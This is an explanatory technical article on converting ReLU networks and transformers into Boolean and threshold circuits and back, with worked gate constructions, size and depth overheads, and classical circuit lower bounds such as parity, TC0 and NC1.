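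A threshold gate, which compares a weighted sum with a set value, takes only two ReLU units if its weights are whole numbers. If z is the sum minus the set value, the gate's output is ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z). A neuron that fires when at least 20 of its 40 inputs are active thus takes two units, compared with some hundreds of AND, OR and NOT gates. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) uses a two-unit gadget to convert whole circuits of threshold gates into networks only twice as deep.

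### Converting a full adder

For a full adder with input bits a and b and a carry c from the previous column, the formulas above give:

1. u = ReLU(a + b − 1), which is a AND b
2. p = a + b − 2u, which is a XOR b
3. v = ReLU(p + c − 1), which is p AND c
4. sum digit = p + c − 2v
5. new carry = 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v)

If a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, then u = ReLU(0) = 0 and p = 1, so v = ReLU(1) = 1. The sum digit is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the new carry is 1 − ReLU(0) = 1. The carry followed by the sum digit is 10 in binary, which equals 2, the correct total.

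The full adder's five gates (counting XOR as one) become three units, because the XOR and the AND in each half adder share one. Computing the outputs directly from t = a + b + c, rather than gate by gate, takes only two units in the same layer. The new carry is ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2), and the sum digit is t minus twice the new carry.

By contrast, the full adder in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) has eight layers. The library converts a description of a Turing machine into a network that simulates it exactly. Each half adder takes three layers and the final OR takes two, because every intermediate bit has to be the output of a ReLU layer. The same small circuit can therefore become a shallow or a fairly deep network, depending on how closely the designer follows the gates.

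### Why the number of units grows linearly

In a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates and NOT gates, each AND or OR gate becomes one unit and NOT gates need none, so there are at most as many units as gates. A unit has two incoming weights, each 1 or −1, and a constant of −1, 0 or 1. Each of these numbers fits in two bits, so the network has at most 6 bits of parameters per gate. If the circuit also has XOR gates, each one needs up to two units. The second unit holds the result so that, in a long chain of XORs, each formula doesn't have to repeat all the earlier ones.

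The size O(sz(C)) that Kalavasis and colleagues give for this direction in Remark 4.8 is therefore correct, as long as connections can skip layers. Unlike the bound for the opposite direction, it does not depend on prompt length, because the circuit already has separate gates for every position.

The weather model's 81-gate circuit has 17 NOT gates, so it becomes a network of 64 units. Its four-gate equivalent becomes a network of three:

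- sun = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₄ − u), where u = ReLU(x₁ + x₅ − 1)
- rain = ReLU(x₅ − x₁)
- snow = x₆

For the prompt "sun rain", x₁ and x₅ are 1 and the other inputs are 0. Then u = 1, and the outputs are 1, 0, 0, which is the one-hot code for sun.

### Copying values from layer to layer

Standard software stores a feedforward network as a list of matrices, and each layer takes input only from the layer before it. A value used by a much later gate therefore has to be copied through every layer in between. Each copy takes one unit, since ReLU(x) = x when x is 0 or 1. Bates starts every layer from the identity matrix, which copies every value, and changes only the rows for the gates he wants to compute.

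Even the three-unit weather network needs four more units just to copy values, for a total of seven. Its first layer computes u and rain and copies x₄ and x₆. Its second layer computes the outer ReLU in the formula for sun and copies rain and snow.

For a circuit with n inputs, s gates and depth d, the network needs at most about (n + s)·d units including the copies, because each value needs at most one unit per layer. Strict layering can therefore multiply the size by the depth. Gál and Jang describe the same increase for circuits in *The Size and Depth of Layered Boolean Circuits*. They call a circuit synchronous if all paths from the inputs to a given gate have the same length, as strict layers require. Any circuit of size s has a synchronous version of size O(s²) that is no deeper.

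Some extra gates are unavoidable in synchronous circuits. Gál and Jang cite a function of n bits, found by Turán, that needs on the order of n log n gates in a synchronous circuit but only on the order of n if inputs may enter at any layer. This bound doesn't immediately carry over to ReLU networks, because one unit can hold a number that encodes several bits, so a network could copy them all at once.

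A network that the trading firm Jane Street built by hand gives an idea of how large such a network can be in practice. The firm's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* recounts how it published the network as a puzzle, with all its weights. The network computes MD5, a function that scrambles a text into 16 bytes, and checks the result against a stored value. A student named Alex found that about 80% of the units in its roughly 1,500 layers only copied a value. By merging these and making similar simplifications, he reduced the network from about 2 million units to 75,000.

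For a translated transformer, multiplying by the full depth probably gives far too many units. The model with 8 billion weights passes 4,096 8-bit numbers per position from layer to layer, or about 33 million bits for 1,000 positions. Even if the circuit were 100,000 gates deep, copying all these bits at every step would take about 3.3 × 10¹² units, a thousandth of the number of gates. Much more of the copying would happen inside the adders and multipliers, where bits are held until a carry arrives. How long they are held depends on the depth of a multiplier, which is a few dozen gates, rather than the depth of the whole circuit.

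### Reading the outputs

If the circuit outputs a single token in one-hot code, the network outputs the same bits. A program can read the token directly from them or treat them as a probability distribution that puts all the probability on that token. If the circuit uses random bits to choose the token, the network needs those bits as inputs too.

If the circuit outputs probabilities, each token has a group of r wires that carry the digits of a binary fraction. A weighted sum with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on turns the group into a number. For example, the wires 1, 0, 1 become 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. The rounded probabilities may not add up to exactly 1. Three tokens with a probability of 1/3 each, rounded down to 8 bits, get 85/256 each, which leaves 1/256 unassigned. The circuit can assign the remainder to one of the tokens, or the program that draws the token can rescale the probabilities.

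Most software applies softmax to the scores a language model outputs. If the circuit outputs a single one-hot token, multiplying that output by a large number is enough. With 50,000 tokens and a factor of 30, softmax gives the chosen token all but about five billionths of the probability. To reproduce a full distribution, the designer can have the circuit compute the original model's scores and leave softmax outside it.

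### Values that are not bits

The gate formulas are guaranteed to work only for inputs of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose slight errors have turned two 1s into 0.9s. AND gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Applying AND to two such results gives 0.6, a third step gives 0.2, and a fourth gives 0. The error doubles at each step until an output that should be 1 is 0.

Alex found a case of this in the Jane Street network that the firm had not intended. For texts longer than 32 characters, the network stored the text's length incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should have been stored as 0s and 1s, but the network produced seven 1s and a "bit" of 130. That value spread through the rest of the computation, and the network no longer computed MD5.

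A second unit can cap such values at 1. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) computes AND as ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(x + y − 2). For bits, the second term is always 0. For inputs of 130 and 1, the first term alone gives 130, but the full formula gives 130 − 129 = 1. The second unit does not correct values slightly below 1, so 0.9 AND 0.9 is still 0.8.

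Small errors need a different remedy, such as applying ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5), which turns any x up to 0.25 into 0 and any x from 0.75 upwards into 1. In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, Wei, Chen and Ma (2021) first simulate each layer of a circuit with two ReLU layers. In a separate step, they rebuild the network so that it tolerates larger disturbances inside its layers.

### Why real-valued inputs are harder

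A network that takes real numbers between 0 and 1 has to turn them into bits before it can use the gates. The first binary digit of x is 0 if x is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so it jumps at 1/2. A ReLU network's output cannot jump, because weighted sums and ReLU are continuous, and so is anything built from them. It can only replace the jump with a steep ramp, where it outputs values such as 0.32, which are not bits.

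Making the ramp steeper narrows the region where this happens but never removes it. Some error in the final output is also unavoidable, because wherever the circuit's output jumps by ε, a continuous function must be off by at least about ε/2 just to one side of the jump.

Theorem 3.7 of Kalavasis and colleagues shows that the error can still be kept small. Let x be a list of n numbers, and let g(x) be the circuit's output, read as a binary fraction, when its input is the first b binary digits of each number. If g changes by at most ε whenever no number in x changes by more than 1/2ᵇ, then there is a ReLU network whose output is within 2ε of g(x) for every x. The network's size and the time needed to construct it are both polynomial in n, b and the number of gates in the circuit.

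They adapted the construction from Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, who used it to approximate functions with circuits that can add, subtract, multiply by constants and take the larger or smaller of two numbers. It has four steps:

1. Make 2n + 1 copies of the input. Leave the first as it is, and shift each further copy up by another 1/(4n·2ᵇ) in every coordinate.
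2. Extract b digits from every number in each copy, using steep ramps.
3. Run the converted circuit on each copy's digits.
4. Output the median of the 2n + 1 results.

For example, when n = 1 and b = 2, the ramp for the first digit is 32(x − 1/2), clipped to [0, 1]. Two ReLU units can compute it, because clipping z to [0, 1] gives ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). To find the second digit, the network subtracts half the first digit from x and applies the same kind of ramp at 1/4.

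| Copy | First digit | Second digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.5725 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.635 | 1 | 0 |

The correct digits of 0.51 are 1 and 0. The first copy lies on the ramp, so its digits are useless, and the circuit may turn them into any number. The other two copies give the right digits, so the median of the three results is correct whatever the first result is.

### Why the median works

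A copy is bad if any of its coordinates is too close to a boundary, meaning less than 1/(8n·2ᵇ) from a multiple of 1/2ᵇ, where a digit changes. In any one coordinate, neighbouring copies are twice that distance apart, so at most one copy can be too close to a given boundary. The copies together span only half the distance between neighbouring boundaries, so they cannot be too close to two different boundaries. Each coordinate therefore makes at most one copy bad. With n coordinates, at most n copies are bad and at least n + 1 are good.

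(Kalavasis and colleagues state that at least n + 2 are good. The example above, with two good copies for n = 1, shows that this is one too many, but the proof needs only n + 1.)

The median of 2n + 1 numbers has n numbers on either side of it in sorted order. If it were larger than every good result, all n + 1 good results would have to fit among the n numbers below it, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a median smaller than every good result. The median therefore lies between two good results, even if the bad ones are enormous.

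An average would not have this property. If two good results are 0.80 and 0.82 and a bad one is 5, the average is about 2.2 and the median is 0.82. Earlier constructions of this kind used the average, but Fearnley and colleagues switched to the median because a single bad copy could make the average too inaccurate.

Finally, the proof compares the good results with g(x) in two steps, first from x to a rounded version of the shifted copy and then from there to the copy itself. It allows an error of ε for each step, or 2ε in total. A single step from x to the copy would be enough, since no copy lies more than half of 1/2ᵇ from x, so the error is at most ε.

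The network finds the median by sorting the results, comparing two numbers at a time. The larger of a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), and the smaller is b − ReLU(b − a), so both use the same ReLU.

The method produces a large network, although its size grows polynomially. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 brightness values, so the network contains 1,569 copies of the converted circuit. If the last step uses the median network that Kratsios and colleagues describe, that step alone adds 8,627 layers, each up to 4,707 units wide.

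### Why tokens avoid the problem

Each entry of a one-hot vector is exactly 0 or 1, so no valid prompt comes near a boundary. The network can therefore feed the entries straight into the converted gates, without ramps, shifted copies or a median, and its output matches the circuit's exactly.

The same is true of any input with a known, limited precision. If a pixel's brightness is always a multiple of 1/256, the expression 256(x − 1/2) + 1, cut off at 0 and 1, gives the first binary digit exactly. It is 0 at 127/256 and 1 at 128/256, and no pixel has a value in between. Kratsios and colleagues use this to convert circuits without error on a digital computer. Theorem 3.7 must handle the difficult values because it covers every real number between 0 and 1, including values a computer never stores.

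### What survives the round trip

Translating a language model into a circuit and back into a network preserves its output on every prompt if the model has fixed precision and a fixed order of operations. For networks with real-valued inputs, the errors from the two translations add up. If the original network is L-Lipschitz, Theorem 3.6 limits the first error to L/2ᵇ and allows ε = 3L/2ᵇ in Theorem 3.7, which limits the second error to 6L/2ᵇ. The round trip then changes the output by at most 7L/2ᵇ, or about 0.011 for L = 100 and b = 16.

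Almost everything else about the model changes. Gates replace the attention heads and the vectors at each position, and the result is a feedforward network about as deep as the circuit, rather than a standard transformer with a few dozen layers. Kratsios and colleagues point to known procedures for converting feedforward networks into transformers, and some transformers can simulate circuits directly, but neither approach recovers the original trained architecture.

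The new network also loses weight sharing. The original model applies the same 8 billion weights at each of 1,000 positions, whereas the new network has separate units for every position. It has a few times 10¹⁵ units with two or three incoming weights each, or roughly a million times as many weights as the original. Obfuscating the circuit between the two translations would add far more. The new network cannot accept a longer prompt, because it has no units for further positions.

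A network built from a circuit is difficult to train further. Training relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights. An AND unit lets the gradient through in only one of its four input cases, when both inputs are 1. If both are 0, the unit's output is flat. If only one is 1, the unit sits exactly at the corner of the ReLU, where software normally sets the slope to 0. Jane Street relied on this kind of obstacle to stop solvers from working backwards from the desired output to the input.

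When training changes the weights, the intermediate values drift away from 0 and 1, and the gates may stop working as gates. Ghoukasian and Kratsios suggest using their converted networks as starting points for further training, but warn that this training isn't guaranteed to preserve the logic. By contrast, the original model doesn't need to preserve any single bit of an intermediate number to keep its output roughly the same.

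The conversion is also easy to notice. Alex could tell from the whole-number weights that nobody had trained the Jane Street network, long before he knew what it computed. An examiner with white-box access to a network of ReLU gates can likewise see that it came from a circuit, but can't tell from that alone what the circuit does or whether it behaves differently on some rare input.

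## Which classical theorems bound the cost of translation?

Several theorems, most of them decades older than language models, bound the size or depth a circuit needs, regardless of the translation method.

### Most functions need enormous circuits

The argument that there are too few small circuits to compute most functions goes back to Claude Shannon, who applied it to circuits of electrical switches in 1949. A closer count gives a sharper bound than Arora and Barak's 2ⁿ/(10n). Each gate in a circuit of s gates takes two inputs, so there are about s² ways to choose them. Renumbering the gates does not change the circuit, which reduces the count to about s choices per gate, or roughly sˢ different circuits. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions from n bits to one bit, because each of the 2ⁿ inputs can have either answer. For sˢ to reach that number, s · log₂ s has to reach 2ⁿ, which happens when s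 is about 2ⁿ/n.

Oleg Lupanov showed in 1958 that about 2ⁿ/n gates are also enough for every function. A simpler construction needs a few times as many gates, but it shows why a circuit can use fewer gates than a plain look-up table. The table for a function of 16 bits has 65,536 rows, which can be divided into 8,192 pieces of eight rows, so that each piece is a function of the last three bits. Only 256 such functions exist, so most pieces occur many times. The circuit computes each of the 256 functions once, with about 800 gates in total, and uses the other 13 bits to pick the right one, with 8,191 selectors of three gates each. The total is about 25,400 gates, compared with about 197,000 for selecting among single rows. Lupanov grouped the repeated patterns more carefully and removed the remaining constant factor.

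For a vocabulary T of 50,000 tokens and a context length k of 1,000, n is 50 million in one-hot code and 16,000 in binary code. Both values are too high for Shannon's formula because many of the bit strings are not prompts. There are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts, or about 2^15,610, so the effective n is about 15,610. There are |T|^(|T|ᵏ) functions that assign one next token to every prompt, and by Shannon's calculation nearly all of them need about |T|ᵏ/k gates, which is a 4,696-digit number here. The direct translation of the model with 8 billion weights has about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ gates, a 16-digit number.

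Models of practical size can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of all next-token functions. Of about 2^(1.5 × 10⁴⁷⁰⁰) such functions, fewer than 2^(10¹⁸) have circuits as small as that model's. This is not evidence that such models are too small for language, because language is far more regular than most next-token functions. Almost all of them are random tables, in which the right answer for one prompt doesn't help predict the answer for any other.

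A counting argument limits how many arbitrary answers a model can store. At 8 bits each, 8 billion weights hold 6.4 × 10¹⁰ bits, and specifying one token out of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. So for any fixed set of more than about 4.1 billion prompts, there is some assignment of next tokens that no setting of the weights can produce.

### Any program becomes a circuit

Turing machines, like neural networks, can be translated into circuits with polynomial overhead. Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer proved in 1979 that a multitape Turing machine running for T steps has an equivalent circuit of O(T log T) gates.

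The proof is difficult because a circuit's wires are fixed, whereas a machine may read a different memory cell depending on its data. Copying the whole memory for every step, as in Arora and Barak's argument about chips, takes on the order of T² gates. Pippenger and Fischer rebuild the machine so that its heads follow the same schedule for all inputs of a given length. The rebuilt machine brings data to the heads in blocks, moving a block of 2ⁱ cells only about once every 2ⁱ steps. Moving blocks of any one size therefore takes a constant amount of work per step on average, and there are about log T block sizes. Because the schedule is fixed, a small group of gates can replace each of the rebuilt machine's steps.

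For T = 10¹⁴ steps, T log₂ T is about 4.7 × 10¹⁵, while T² is 10²⁸. An ordinary computer can access any memory address directly. A Turing machine cannot, but it can simulate the computer with a polynomial slowdown. So any program that evaluates a language model has a circuit whose size is polynomial in the program's running time.

A standard transformer hardly needs the rebuilding because its schedule is already fixed. The program that runs it multiplies by the same weights in the same order for every prompt. The exceptions are steps such as looking up a token's vector or choosing which experts to use, and the direct translation includes every possibility for these steps.

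The converse is weaker, because a family of circuits need not come from any one program. The circuit for inputs of length 1,001 may have nothing in common with the circuit for length 1,000, and the effort of finding a circuit does not count towards its size. Theorists call such families nonuniform. Lance Fortnow long regarded this freedom as a technicality, but on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) he compares it to machine learning, where a lengthy training process fixes the weights, which serve as the nonuniform circuit.

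### Parity and the two constant-depth classes

The theorems above concern circuit size and place no limit on depth. AC0 is the class of functions that have circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. TC0 also allows threshold gates. Both definitions refer to a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and "constant" means that the depth stays the same as n grows. A single model with a fixed context length belongs to both classes, since a two-layer table can compute any finite function. The classes are informative only when the prompt length or numerical precision is allowed to grow.

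Parity, the function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, separates the two. Two layers of threshold gates can compute it. In the first layer, gate gⱼ outputs 1 if at least j inputs are 1. The last gate outputs 1 if g₁ − g₂ + g₃ − g₄ + … is at least 1. With three 1s among four inputs, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, and with two 1s it is 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0. For 40 bits, the circuit has 41 gates.

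Suppose the circuit is instead a layer of AND gates followed by one OR gate. Each AND gate has to test all 40 inputs, because flipping any one of them changes the answer. The circuit therefore needs one AND gate for each of the 2³⁹ combinations of input values with an odd number of 1s, or about 550 billion. Adding a fixed number of layers reduces the number of gates, but that number still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved this in the early 1980s, and Ajtai proved it independently. Johan Håstad showed in 1986 that a circuit of depth d needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n inputs, where c is a positive constant that depends only on d.

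The proof fixes most of the inputs at random. An OR gate with a thousand inputs almost certainly receives a 1, and an AND gate with a thousand inputs almost certainly receives a 0, so both become constant. The other gates depend on few of the unfixed inputs. Håstad's main lemma is that an OR of such small ANDs can almost always be rewritten as an AND of small ORs. This rewrite gives two neighbouring layers the same kind of gate, so they merge and the circuit loses a layer. Repeating this leaves a circuit so simple that fixing a few more inputs makes its output constant. Parity still varies while any input is free, so the circuit cannot have computed parity.

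For three layers, the exponent in Håstad's lower bound for parity grows like √n. Parity has circuits that match this bound, so any stronger bound has to be for another function. Chukhin and later *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) raised the exponent by a slowly growing factor.

Parity takes few gates if the circuit's depth can grow with the number of input bits. A chain of 39 XORs computes the parity of 40 bits, and at four gates per XOR that is 156 gates. A translation into AND, OR and NOT gates can therefore stay small, but it can't be both small and constant in depth if the model has to count.

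### Arithmetic in constant depth

Multiplication is also outside AC0, because it can be used to count 1s. In decimal, 111 × 111 = 12,321, and the middle digit is the number of 1s in the first factor. If the first factor is 101, the product is 11,211, with a 2 in the middle. The same method works in binary if enough zeros separate the input bits to keep carries from reaching the next group. The lowest bit of the middle group is then the parity of the inputs, so an AC0 circuit for multiplication would also give one for parity.

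With threshold gates, constant depth is enough to multiply two n-bit numbers. Long multiplication reduces to adding n shifted rows, and threshold gates can count the 1s in every column at once. Each count has only about log n bits, so writing the counts in shifted rows leaves about log n numbers to add instead of n. A constant number of further layers completes the sum.

Division took longer to settle. Beame, Cook and Hoover found the main idea in 1986, and in 2002 Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved that a very simple rule can generate constant-depth threshold circuits for division and for the product of n numbers. Because the rule is so simple, the circuits' wiring contains no hard-to-find information.

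The method replaces each number by its remainders after division by many small primes. Modulo a prime, the circuit can multiply nonzero remainders by adding exponents. For the prime 7, the powers 3¹ to 3⁶ leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every nonzero remainder is a power of 3. To multiply 2, 4 and 5, the circuit looks up their exponents, which are also 2, 4 and 5, and adds them to get 11. The remainders repeat every six powers, so 3¹¹ leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. Direct calculation gives the same result, since 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 = 5 × 7 + 5. The circuit does this for all the primes in parallel and then rebuilds the product from its remainders. Rebuilding is the hardest part, and Hesse, Allender and Barrington made their advance in this step.

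To divide by y, the circuit first shifts y so that it lies between 1/2 and 1. It then sets u = 1 − y and sums the series 1/y = 1 + u + u² + u³ + …, where each term is a product of copies of u. About n terms give n correct bits. Similar series compute exponentials over a limited range. The products, quotients and exponentials in a transformer therefore need only a fixed number of threshold layers, however many bits the numbers have.

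A threshold gate with n inputs can be built from two-input gates in depth proportional to log n, using a tree of adders to count the active inputs. TC0 therefore lies inside NC1, the class of functions computed by logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates.

### How many bits a weight needs

The weights of a threshold gate can be any real numbers, even ones with infinitely many digits. Saburo Muroga and his colleagues proved in the 1960s that if the inputs are bits, any threshold gate with n inputs has an equivalent whose weights are whole numbers of O(n log n) bits.

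In the proof, each input is 1 or −1. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs imposes one linear inequality on the n + 1 unknowns, which are the weights and the threshold. If the inequalities have a solution, they have one in which n + 1 of them hold as equations. Cramer's rule expresses this solution as fractions of determinants whose entries are all 1 or −1. The fractions have the same denominator, so multiplying by it gives whole numbers. Hadamard's inequality limits the size of the determinants. After cancelling a common factor of 2ⁿ, every weight is at most (n + 1)^((n+1)/2)/2ⁿ.

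For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, that comes to about 20,500 bits per weight. Language models use 16 bits or fewer, so the theorem bounds the worst case but doesn't predict the precision used in practice. Håstad proved in 1994 that some gates do need weights nearly this large. Still, any network of threshold units with binary inputs has an equivalent Boolean circuit whose size is polynomial in its number of connections, even if its weights have unlimited precision.

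Large weights also save at most one layer. A majority gate is a threshold gate that outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1, and it imitates a whole-number weight by taking the same wire several times. To test whether 3x + 2y + z is at least 4, for example, it takes three copies of x, two of y, one of z and two constant zeros, for eight inputs in total. This becomes impractical for large weights. A single threshold gate can compare two 16-bit numbers by giving the digits the weights 1, 2, 4, up to 32,768, with minus signs for the second number. A majority gate would need more than 131,000 copies of the wires, and each further bit doubles that number.

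Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov proved in 1992 that majority gates can nevertheless replace threshold gates with arbitrary weights. A circuit of constant depth d becomes a majority circuit of depth d + 1, and its size stays polynomial. They show that the output of a gate with large weights is very close to an average of the outputs of many randomly chosen gates with small weights. The gate in the next layer already computes a weighted sum, so it can average the outputs of the small-weight gates itself. The final gate has no layer after it, so the construction adds one. TC0 is therefore the same class whether it is defined with majority gates or with threshold gates of arbitrary weights.

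### Networks with smooth units

Many neural networks use smooth units, such as the sigmoid, whose output rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. These units pass on real numbers rather than bits. Maass, Schnitger and Sontag showed in 1991 that some functions can be computed by a two-layer circuit with a constant number of sigmoid gates, while two-layer threshold circuits need more and more gates as n grows. But for any constant depth, sigmoid and threshold circuits of polynomial size compute the same Boolean functions, provided that the weights are polynomially bounded and the network's final value stays clearly above or below the cut-off that separates an output of 0 from an output of 1.

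A smooth unit can be turned into N threshold gates by replacing the sigmoid's curve with a staircase of N small steps, one per gate. Each gate switches on when the weighted sum passes a certain point, and the gate in the next layer adds up the steps. The staircase differs from the sigmoid by at most 1/N, but later layers magnify this error.

Suppose the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most 100, and the curve is never steeper than 1. The error is then at most 101/N after two layers and 10,101/N after three. If the final value always differs from the cut-off by at least 0.1, a three-layer network needs slightly more than 101,000 steps per unit. With 32 layers, the same calculation gives about 10⁶³ steps. The overhead is polynomial only because the theorem fixes the depth, and the exponent grows with each layer. Storing the values in binary is far better for deep networks,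 since about 210 binary digits give the same accuracy as 10⁶³ steps.

In 1993, Maass removed the condition on the weights for networks with piecewise-polynomial units, such as ReLUs. A somewhat larger and deeper threshold network with weights of −1, 0 and 1 can replace any such network that has constant depth and whose inputs and outputs are bits, even if the original has arbitrary real weights.

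### Lower bounds for particular functions

Shannon's argument proves that hard functions exist but doesn't identify one. Showing that a particular task requires a large model takes a lower bound for that task, and few are known. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (November 2026) reported that not even a lower bound growing faster than n was known for any function in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

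In a preprint published the same month, an OpenAI model proved such a bound for element distinctness, the problem of checking whether a list's entries are all different. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, element distinctness requires at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive constant a. OpenAI had not drawn attention to the result, and the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it inside a long proof about matrices.

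For a prompt, the corresponding question is whether any token occurs twice. With a fixed vocabulary, a circuit can check each vocabulary token separately using about three gates per one-hot wire, so its size grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. The bound, however, applies to lists whose entries come from a range that grows with the list.

The preprint's main theorem is that any circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions (Infobae, *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática*, 2026). An algorithm that OpenAI released in October, listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), comes close to this bound for large n. For n = 4,096, the obvious method takes about 69 billion multiplications and the lower bound is about 67 million, so no method can reduce the number of multiplications by more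 than a factor of about 1,000. The theorem applies to circuits whose gates do arithmetic on entire numbers rather than individual bits, and both matrices are inputs. This resembles the comparison of positions in attention, but the theorem does not cover multiplication by a model's weights, which are constants.

Another result from November 2026 is Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means that circuits built from addition and multiplication gates need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the bound does not carry over to Boolean circuits, which may be much more powerful because they can work on individual bits.

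Pippenger and Fischer's theorem implies that a superpolynomial lower bound on Boolean circuit size for any problem in NP would prove P ≠ NP. This would mean that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly have no fast algorithm. Fortnow considers the question still "far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, Aaronson (2026) posted *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, in which he expects a proof soon.

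The known bounds for constant-depth threshold circuits are also weak. In 2025, Fortnow pointed out that nobody could rule out TC0 circuits even for all of NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, from June 2026, still lists superpolynomial bounds for TC0 among the central open problems. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds* (Nag, 2026) proves that circuits with only two layers of threshold gates need nearly n³ wires to solve a certain very hard problem, but this bound is still polynomial.

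One reason is the natural proofs barrier, which Razborov and Rudich identified in the 1990s. Many lower-bound proofs find a property that most functions have, that no function with a small circuit has, and that is easy to check from a function's truth table. Such a property for TC0 would provide an efficient test to distinguish random functions from those in TC0. But cryptographers believe that TC0 contains pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) lists the random fixing of inputs, which works well against AC0, among the methods that this barrier rules out for TC0.

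Williams found a way around the barrier by showing that faster algorithms for finding an input that makes a circuit output 1 imply lower bounds for such circuits. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an unexpectedly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted version of this search, that AI systems found in October 2026. But turning a general circuit into a 3-SAT problem adds a variable for each gate. The new algorithm therefore beats trying all 2ⁿ inputs only if the number of gates is at most roughly proportional to n, whereas TC0 allows any polynomial number.

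Whether TC0 is smaller than NC1 appears to have been an open question as of early December 2026. A claim that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot do some task in NC1 therefore has to assume that the two classes differ.

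## Which circuits match transformers of fixed depth?

Circuits of polynomial size can probably compute more than transformers with a fixed number of layers. A circuit can get deeper as its input gets longer, so it can work through a long input one item at a time. A transformer processes all positions at once, and one with 32 layers performs the same number of sequential steps however long the prompt is.

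*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a task that can be pictured using five cups. Each item in the prompt describes one way of rearranging the cups, and the task is to decide whether all n rearrangements, carried out in order, return every cup to its starting place. A circuit can track the cups with a fixed number of gates per rearrangement. It can also combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in depth proportional to log n. But David Barrington proved in 1986 that this task is as hard as any in NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as complexity theorists usually assume, no constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can do it for every n.

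The two constant-depth classes, AC0 and TC0, are much closer to what fixed-depth transformers can compute. For an exact match, theorists also have to restrict how the circuits for different prompt lengths relate to each other.

### One procedure for every prompt length

Without further conditions, the circuit families in AC0 and TC0 are unrealistically powerful. For example, suppose the circuit for inputs of length n ignores its input and outputs 1 if the nth Turing machine in a fixed numbering eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever. Each circuit is a single constant, so the family belongs to AC0, but together the circuits solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal give this example to explain why they wanted a better upper bound on transformers than a nonuniform class.

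A family is uniform if one simple procedure builds the circuit for every length. In the most common version, called logspace uniformity, a single Turing machine receives n and prints the nth circuit using only O(log n) bits of working memory. For n of one million, a counter takes 20 bits, so the machine can keep a few counters but cannot store the circuit it is printing. The two-layer threshold circuit for parity is logspace uniform. To print its first layer, the machine counts from 1 to n and prints one gate for each number. The halting family is not uniform, because no machine can compute which constant to print for every n.

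Transformers have the same problem if a designer may choose new weights for every prompt length. A fully uniform family avoids it by using the same weights for every length. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, let the weights and positional encodings change with the prompt length n, but require that a Turing machine with O(log n) bits of memory can compute them. They point out that developers do build larger models for longer contexts. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta doubled the width of its largest model and extended the context from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens.

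### Why transformers fit into TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal limit each position to c·log n bits for a prompt of n tokens. That is enough to store the position's own number and pointers to a few other positions, but not a copy of the whole prompt. The limit also keeps the size of their look-up tables polynomial in n, and each look-up takes three levels of gates.

The circuit for one transformer layer has five stages. Let a be the depth of a threshold circuit that adds n numbers.

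1. Look up how relevant each position is to each other position (3 levels).
2. For each position, add up the n relevances (a levels).
3. Look up each product of a normalised relevance and a vector (3 levels).
4. Add up the n products (a levels).
5. Look up the position's new vector from its old one and the attention results (3 levels).

One layer therefore takes 9 + 2a levels. Three more levels at the start look up the tokens, so a transformer with D layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)D. Only the additions in this circuit need threshold gates. If a were 10, a 32-layer model would become a circuit of depth 931. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper, because the circuit handles all pairs of positions in parallel.

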